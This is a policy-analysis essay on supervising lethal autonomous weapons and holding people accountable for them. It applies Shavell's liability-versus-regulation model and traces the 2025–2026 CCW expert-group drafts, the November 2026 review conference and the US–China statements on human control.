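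| Update made after the review | Recognize the change, repeat tests and review the weapon again | An official who broke a clear update rule; the state | Updates that no internal rule clearly covers |
| Enemy deception | Test against deception and warn commanders about new tricks | The enemy officer; the commander if the trick was already known | The first use of a new trick |

Supervision before use is most valuable against faults that could recur on every mission, such as a gap in the training data or a badly chosen threshold. One correction protects civilians wherever forces use the weapon. The threat of punishment does little to make commanders avoid faults they don't know about. It is more useful against a commander tempted to ignore a condition on the weapon's use or an operator tempted to stop watching, since no reviewer can check those decisions months in advance.

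Verdiesen found gaps in oversight during the mission. Schipper agrees, but adds that oversight is also weak before the mission, because engineers struggle to show that software will stay reliable outside the conditions in which they trained it. A commander who follows the approved limits may therefore be relying on limits that nobody could properly test.

Several causes can also combine. Suppose engineers lowered the threshold, the operator was watching six munitions and the commander extended the search area by two kilometres. Each can argue that the strike would not have happened without the others' actions. Investigators could replay the attack in a simulation and change one factor at a time. If the previous version of the software would have spared the bus, the update was one of the causes. Schipper's interviewees expected such reconstructions to be easier with machine logs than with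 human memory, but a loitering munition usually destroys the logs it carries. One of their suggestions was to send an observation drone to record the attack, which would help unless the enemy jammed it or shot it down.

### Safety rules and liability in Shavell's model

Governments face a similar choice with ordinary accidents. They can regulate safety in advance or make people pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that affect which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

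Liability has an advantage when the people who create a risk understand it better than the government does. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator cannot see how much harm each person might cause and has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average case, so it requires too much care from the least dangerous people and too little from the most dangerous. Similarly, a rule requiring commanders to count traffic for ten minutes before releasing a munition would waste time in an empty desert and might be inadequate near a town.

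With autonomous weapons, knowledge of the risk is divided between the commander, who knows the road, and the test engineers, who know how often the software fails. An extended version of Shavell's model covers this by assuming that the regulator has some information the other parties lack. If those parties underestimate the risk, liability alone makes them take too little care, and a safety rule can correct this. Shavell assumes that the regulator does not share its information, which may be too technical to pass on. An army can sometimes do better by telling the commander the failure rate.

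The next two factors explain why a threat of punishment may be too weak. Suppose a wrongful strike causes 100 units of harm. Without extra care, the chance of such a strike is 10%, so the expected harm is 10 units. Extra care imposes a burden of 3 units and cuts the chance to 4%, which lowers the expected harm to 4. Someone should take the extra care, because it prevents 6 units of expected harm for a burden of 3.

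In the model, people choose the level of care that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost of care + chance of harm × chance of a sanction × size of the sanction

People who always had to pay the full 100 would take the extra care, because it would cut their expected payment by 6 and cost only 3. But suppose the operator faces a sanction after only one wrongful strike in five, and the maximum penalty is 50. The expected penalty is then 10% × 20% × 50 = 1 without extra care and 4% × 20% × 50 = 0.4 with it. Extra care saves the operator only 0.6 but costs 3, so the operator has no financial reason to take it.

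| Arrangement | Expected penalty without care | Expected penalty with care | Operator's gain, before paying 3 for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain liability for the full harm | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Sanction after one strike in five, maximum 50 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The same, but careful operators are exempt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check of one mission in ten before release, penalty of 50 for lack of care | 5 | 0 | 5 |

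The third row is closer to criminal law and military discipline, which normally require fault. Exempting careful operators raises the gain to 1, which is still too little. With a maximum penalty of 50, care would be worthwhile only if the chance of a sanction after a careless strike rose from 20% to more than 60%.

Checks before release can work with a much lower rate of enforcement, because they can catch carelessness on missions that would have ended harmlessly. A careless operator's chance of punishment per mission is 2% in the second and third rows and 10% in the fourth. But before release, an inspector can only check care the operator has already taken, such as counting the traffic, and not whether the operator will still be paying attention 80 minutes later.

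The final factor, administrative cost, favours liability because nobody has to investigate missions that cause no harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a $2,000 restaurant sprinkler system that reduces the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. A regulator who checks every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. Under liability, the threat of being sued persuades owners to install sprinklers, so only 1% of restaurants have fires. A court that makes the same $500 check only after fires therefore spends an average of $5 per restaurant.

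This comparison assumes that a check costs the same before and after an accident. Shavell acknowledges that an accident may destroy evidence and make the later check more expensive. This normally happens when a munition explodes on its target. In the bus example, 4% of careful missions still end in a wrongful strike, so investigating strikes is cheaper than checking every mission unless an investigation costs more than 25 times as much as a check. If inspectors check only one mission in ten, investigating strikes is no longer cheaper once an investigation costs more than 2.5 times as much as a check.

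Shavell recommends using both regulation and liability in many situations. In one example from the 1983 model, people could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best rule required each of them to spend $86.12 on care. If they could also pay up to $80,000 in damages and faced a 90% chance of being sued, the best rule required only $70, because the threat of a lawsuit led the more dangerous people to spend more than the rule required. If they could pay only up to $60,000 and faced a 50% chance of being sued, the best rule again required $86.12, and liability added nothing.

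The operator in the bus example faces an even weaker threat than that last group. Taken literally, Shavell's model suggests that supervision would have to provide nearly all of the operator's incentive to take care. A state can afford to pay damages in full, so making it liable could create a stronger incentive, but only if victims can find a court that will hear their case.

### Why the model fits soldiers badly

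The model assumes that people weigh their own burden against the penalties they expect. For a soldier, ten more minutes of checking may mean ten more minutes within range of enemy artillery. The operator could then put the burden of checking at far more than 3, and few penalties would outweigh the danger. An operator acting under orders may also have no choice about how much care to take, in which case the threat of a penalty has to reach the officer who gave the order.

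Soldiers also have reasons besides punishment to take care. Commanders told Schipper that respecting the law of war was part of their professional identity. If they behave as they say, 0.6 understates their incentive to be careful, although such statements are weak evidence of what they would do under fire. For a soldier, the cap of 50 also depends more on what courts and commanders are willing to impose than on what the soldier can pay, because someone with no savings can still lose a career or go to prison.

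A more serious difficulty is that Shavell's model assumes a regulator that tries to minimize total costs, including the harm to victims. A defence ministry wants the weapons it supervises for its own use, and the people they endanger are mostly foreigners who cannot vote. It may therefore set too low a standard even if it knows the risk perfectly. In the model, weak liability is a reason for more supervision. That reasoning holds only if the supervisors give proper weight to civilian lives, so an independent reviewer matters more in war than the economic comparison suggests.

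### How each approach affects the other

Good supervision makes later liability easier to establish. A test report can show that a weakness was foreseeable, and a signature can show that the commander was warned about it. One of Schipper's interviewees thought it wrong to hold people accountable for something they could not have known would happen. Test records can also help careful commanders show that they could not have foreseen a failure.

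Liability can improve supervision in return. An official who may later have to explain an approval in public has more reason to ask why the testers used no buses. Investigators' findings about one strike can also help prevent another, if developers add the bus to the training data and testers add it to the trials. Someone has to be responsible for passing on these findings, or the army may punish an operator and leave the software unchanged.

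A certificate of approval can give a weapon's user an excuse, even though it covers only the risks that reviewers considered. In American negligence law, obeying a safety regulation counts as evidence of care but is not a complete defence. Shavell defends this rule with the example of oily rags in a storage closet. If fire regulations do not mention the rags, it does not follow that regulators judged them safe, because no regulator can list every worthwhile precaution. Likewise, reviewers who approved a munition for roads with light traffic may not have considered the hour when children leave school. The certificate should state that the commander still has to judge the risk on the day.

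Naming an operator as responsible can similarly excuse the designer. If the manual makes the operator responsible for every strike, the manufacturer can blame the operator for errors caused by a confusing display, and has less reason to improve the display. An army that names responsible operators should therefore require investigators to examine the display, the workload and the available time before they decide whether the operator was at fault.

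Fear of punishment can also damage the records that supervisors need. Schipper's interviewees described soldiers who feel that an honest report would betray a comrade. After a Dutch airstrike on Hawija, Iraq, killed dozens of civilians in 2015, early reports gave the collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been more accurate. Schipper suspects this may have been an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Automatic logs would make such misreporting harder, but people would still decide which logs to keep and how to describe them. Test engineers might also hesitate to write down doubts that a prosecutor could later read.

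Dutch procedure creates another conflict. If the public prosecutor suspects a crime after a strike, the defence ministry must stop its own inquiry. This helps keep the criminal case independent of the military. But the prosecutor's job is to find a guilty person, and in the meantime nobody may be looking for the fault that made the software attack a bus. The ministry could stop using every munition with the same software until the case ends, or the law could let independent engineers continue a technical investigation alongside the criminal one.

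## What states have agreed and what they dispute

An army can adopt most of the safeguards discussed so far on its own, including signed warnings, better records and a new review after each important update. It can also abandon them, and the people it endangers abroad have no say. The states party to the CCW have therefore discussed common rules since 2014. In September 2026 their experts agreed on a detailed text, but it has no legal force, and governments still disagree about whether it should become a treaty.

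### From guiding principles to a draft

The parties created the group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States are to keep the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, review their legality and assess risks during design and testing. The principles cover both supervision and accountability only in general terms, with no guidance on how realistic the tests should be or who should investigate a wrongful strike.

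In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let governments draft together before agreeing whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a working draft over two and a half years of talks. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of supporters above 70.

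The group adopted the final elements on 4 September 2026. The quotations below come from an earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025, unless noted. Transcripts of the last session and comments on later drafts show how much of that text changed.

### Which weapons the text covers

Hours before the group adopted its description of a lethal autonomous weapon, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or main function. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. On this reading, Patriot would probably qualify even when its crew approves every launch, because it has an automatic mode in which it can attack aircraft by itself.

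The chair also explained an exclusion for a "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It applies if the people planning or carrying out the attack have selected the group themselves, such as a particular formation, but not if they specify only a class of targets and leave the weapon to identify which objects belong to that class. The US directive makes almost the same distinction, between a particular formation of tanks and a type of tank. This agreement is useful because it means a state cannot exclude a weapon from the description merely by having a person write its target profile.

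### What "must" and "should" mean in a text that binds nobody

The December draft uses "must" for some provisions and "should" for others. The draft is not a treaty, so neither word creates a legal duty. Governments still argued over which to use, because "must" may influence the wording of a later treaty and implies that a duty already exists in law.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent that it is already bound. Türkiye is not party to Additional Protocol I and did not want its agreement to count as evidence that the Protocol's rules bind all states.

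The table compares the December draft with what is known of the later versions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Should | Became "must", in accordance with each state's obligations |
| Review after modification | Should, if the effect is "significant" | The test became a "material" effect |
| Testing | Should, including "realistic simulations" | "Realistic" was missing from the version debated on 2 September |
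| Predictability and traceability | No separate requirement | Restored by July 2026, then disputed |
| Bias in data and automation bias | Should reduce both "as much as possible" | Safeguards against bias remained on 3 September |
| Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Should | Remained in the July draft |
| Use only against "military objects" | Should | Removed by July |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | Removed on 3 September |
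| Individual accountability | Must | Still "must" on 2 September |
| Investigation of incidents | Must have "effective internal mechanisms" | Shortened on 3 September |

In December, almost all the provisions on supervision before use were recommendations, while most of those on accountability were worded as duties. This is because humanitarian law already requires states to suppress violations but has no rule on, for example, how to choose training images. But the recommended measures are the ones that could prevent a repeated software error.

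### Supervision before use

Legal review is the main exception, because it became a "must" during 2026. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security supported the change on 2 September because most states already have a legal duty to review new weapons. But the text qualifies the requirement by referring to each state's own obligations, so the change adds little for a state that denies having such a duty. Ukraine argued that treaty membership is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons, because some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews and some of its parties have none. It regards review as an emerging international standard that the text could help to develop.

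The agreement on modified weapons is more useful. The December draft called for a review when a change had a "significant" effect on how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Britain proposed "material" instead, because lawyers who review weapons already know that term, and the chair adopted it throughout the text. That wording is also close to the test Buchan proposes. But the provision does not specify who must notice the change.

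States disagreed more about testing. The July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable" surroundings, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). By 2 September the draft no longer included either word. Australia, Mexico and others wanted "realistic" back, while Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might show how the weapon would perform. The speaker for Utrecht University warned that without "variable", a state could test in a narrow range of surroundings that did not match real operations. This is a serious concern, because good results in open country are little evidence of how a weapon will perform in towns.

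States argued hardest over a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft did not include this as a separate requirement, but the July draft did. On 2 September, Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep this language. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan preferred to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. The United Arab Emirates had asked what standard a weapon would have to meet.

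Britain objected to "traceable" in particular. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the debate, its delegate said the word does not usually mean tracing an attack back to a responsible person. Engineers use it to mean the ability to reconstruct a system's data, development and decisions, so the delegate wanted to refer only to explainability. But traceability and explainability are different enough to justify separate terms. An investigator who has the exact software version and sensor data can replay an attack but still be unable to explain the result, and a plausible explanation is of little use if nobody kept the data needed to check it.

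The Utrecht University speaker suggested a practical way to resolve the dispute. Other paragraphs already covered most of what the disputed terms meant, for example by banning the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. They covered traceability least, so the speaker proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. That sentence would have been more useful to an investigator than the word "traceable".

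The next day, the chair presented a new draft. He acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the paragraph on understanding the weapon, and said he had clarified what those terms meant and required. He also changed the basic requirement so that states would ensure that the weapon's use and effects *can be* understood, because they can hardly guarantee that somebody *does* understand them. This is a fair point about language, but it weakens the safeguard, because a weapon with a clear manual could meet the requirement even if the commander never read it.

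### Limits on use and the wording on human control

The December draft prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). It then lists measures to keep human control. States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission, including by learning during it, without human intervention.

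These are largely the limits that help a commander judge an attack in advance. But the draft sets no maximum area or duration, and it would be hard to choose one that suited both a ship's missile defence and a loitering munition. The draft also calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition that eventually destroys itself could therefore follow the recommendation even if nobody could stop its attacks before then.

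Türkiye interpreted the limit on changing missions narrowly, as still allowing a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within bounds that a human has already authorized. That seems sensible for navigation, such as steering around a storm. Self-protection is more troubling, because a weapon that fires on whatever threatens it may attack someone its commander never considered.

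The group changed its wording on human control from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" by September, which attaches "human" only to the second noun. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to apply "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. The change may not matter much if any later treaty keeps that clarification. Without it, a state could argue that a programmed boundary provides the control and that a person's judgement at the planning stage is enough.

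The United States had opposed the longer phrase for a different reason. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation argued in 2025 that "human control" is a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. It also argued that states already interpreted such terms differently, and that combining judgement with control in a single standard would make the problem worse. It preferred to set out the existing rules in detail and list measures that help to implement them. But these measures are only recommendations. If the general standard is not a legal requirement either, a state can reject both and still claim to support the text.

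Two other limits were removed. One was the recommendation to use the weapons only against military objects. The ICRC wants to restore it in a stricter form that limits targets to objects that are military by nature, because a bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time a munition detects it.

The other was the paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair removed it on 3 September because some delegations regarded "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. The paragraph also had drafting problems. Australia wanted any future treaty to set out exceptions for work on countermeasures, and Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph,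 the elements focus on the state that uses a weapon and do less to restrain one that sells it. Armenia had also asked for a provision on transfers and the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands, but the revised draft did not include one.

### Accountability after use

Under the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons. States must ensure "individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must also take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents.

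The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the provision that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but argued in March that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control of the weapon. This is a good argument against blaming an operator who had no time to intervene, but a state can still be held responsible for an attack that no individual could control.

Existing law also provides less than the term "individual accountability" implies. The draft requires such accountability only in accordance with a state's obligations under humanitarian law, so the strict mental requirements for war crimes would still prevent many convictions.

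The duty to investigate applies only to incidents that "may involve violations" of humanitarian law, so an army could avoid it by calling a strike a technical failure. It would be better if the duty applied to any unexpected attack that killed or injured a civilian, whatever the army first believed about the cause.

The draft also leaves the investigation to the state's "internal" procedures. Peru suggested deleting that word, and Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations is part of customary law, not purely a domestic matter. The chair instead kept only the essence of the paragraph in the version of 3 September, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", as he put it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

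### What the text leaves out

The December draft requires a "responsible chain of command" but not a named operator for each weapon. It does not require an army to record who in that chain accepted a particular risk or took over during a mission.

The draft does not provide for outside inspection either, so no international body would see test reports or visit a test range. It encourages states to exchange their practices on legal review, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye recorded its understanding that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data. States have good reasons to keep such details from enemies, but they could let a small group of cleared foreign experts examine a weapon's tests without releasing the software.

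The draft has no provision on compensation. On 2 September an observer organization, IHLYI, urged states to make it easier for victims to sue in civil courts and to consider the responsibility of private developers. Neither idea was among the main changes the chair presented the next day. Relatives of people killed by a faulty weapon would therefore still depend on a voluntary payment or on the existing law of state responsibility, under which few courts can hear such claims.

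The most disputed omission from the text is a ban on weapons that target people. In August, the ICRC proposed banning any weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that armed groups would acquire and misuse these weapons, and that police would adopt them even though human rights law generally allows force only when absolutely necessary. Human Rights Watch supports the same ban but was willing to leave it for treaty negotiations. Despite the omission, the ICRC considered the text a strong enough basis to start negotiations.

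### Is existing law enough?

Russia denies that states need new prohibitions. It told a preparatory meeting for the review conference in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons can reduce harm in war. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide the form of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye likewise opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

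The legal part of this argument is sound. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not depend on the technology, and a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack already has a duty not to use it. A badly worded new standard could weaken these rules by giving armies a simpler test to pass. Governments could do much more to explain how existing law applies. UNODA lists a field manual by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that works through realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Delegates could try some of the institute's scenarios in four workshops during their final session.

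Austria answers that states need legal clarity, because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law they all claim to follow. The dispute over whether countries outside Additional Protocol I must review their weapons supports this concern. A treaty that required reviews and tests would settle that question for any of those countries that joined.

Better compliance with existing law would close some gaps. Many parties to the Protocol could begin by carrying out the reviews they have already promised. Other gaps would remain even if every state obeyed every current rule. Victims of an unforeseeable malfunction might be owed nothing, and an army could lawfully use a weapon that targets soldiers in a setting where the risk to everyone else was low. Whether states should change these results is a political and moral question that they cannot settle by pointing out that existing law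 applies.

Turning the agreed elements into a treaty would not settle that question either. If Türkiye is right that they reflect existing duties, a treaty containing only those elements would clarify the rules and give some of the recommendations legal force, but it would not add compensation or a ban on targeting people. Supporters of a treaty would have to persuade other states to accept those two measures separately.

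### The review conference of November 2026

The experts had recommended to the review conference that the parties consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. Human Rights Watch thought the adopted report failed to reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW).

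The large military powers took more varied positions than that complaint might suggest. On 3 September the United States had praised the revised text as robust enough to "move the conversation forward", although it still wanted technical corrections to how the text described the law. China told the preparatory meeting that it supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and kept its broad support. Russia was also willing to continue, but in a forum for discussion.

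The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC called on governments to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The ICRC had earlier asked them to negotiate a treaty in 2027.

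The states did not agree to start negotiating legally binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. On 20 November the conference instead decided that the experts would continue drafting rules until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It left the experts to recommend whether those rules should be legally binding. Ziegler presents this as a minimal result for a conference of 128 states in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

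Under the new mandate, the group will work on an actual text and must address its legal status. But the mandate postpones the main dispute, and the CCW's parties still decide by consensus, so a state that blocked treaty negotiations in 2026 could do the same in 2028. Two more years could help if governments use them to settle technical questions, such as how realistic tests should be and which records an army must keep. Armies can field new weapons in the meantime.

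The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Human control after the US–China summit

The presidents of the United States and China also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to China's account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

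These statements are too vague to show that both governments accept a common rule. A commander who draws a search area and releases a munition is "involved" in the decision, even if nobody sees the target before the strike. The Chinese phrase is stronger, but it concerns AI in general and does not specify what control over a weapon requires. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is clearer because it identifies the decision that people must make.

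### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one without the agreement of every party to the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, in processes that no single government could block. The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it.

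Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. Russia is partly defending its own veto, but the worry that other forums would leave out major military powers is reasonable. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia decided to leave it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could contain much stronger rules on testing, investigation and compensation, but it would bind only the states that joined.
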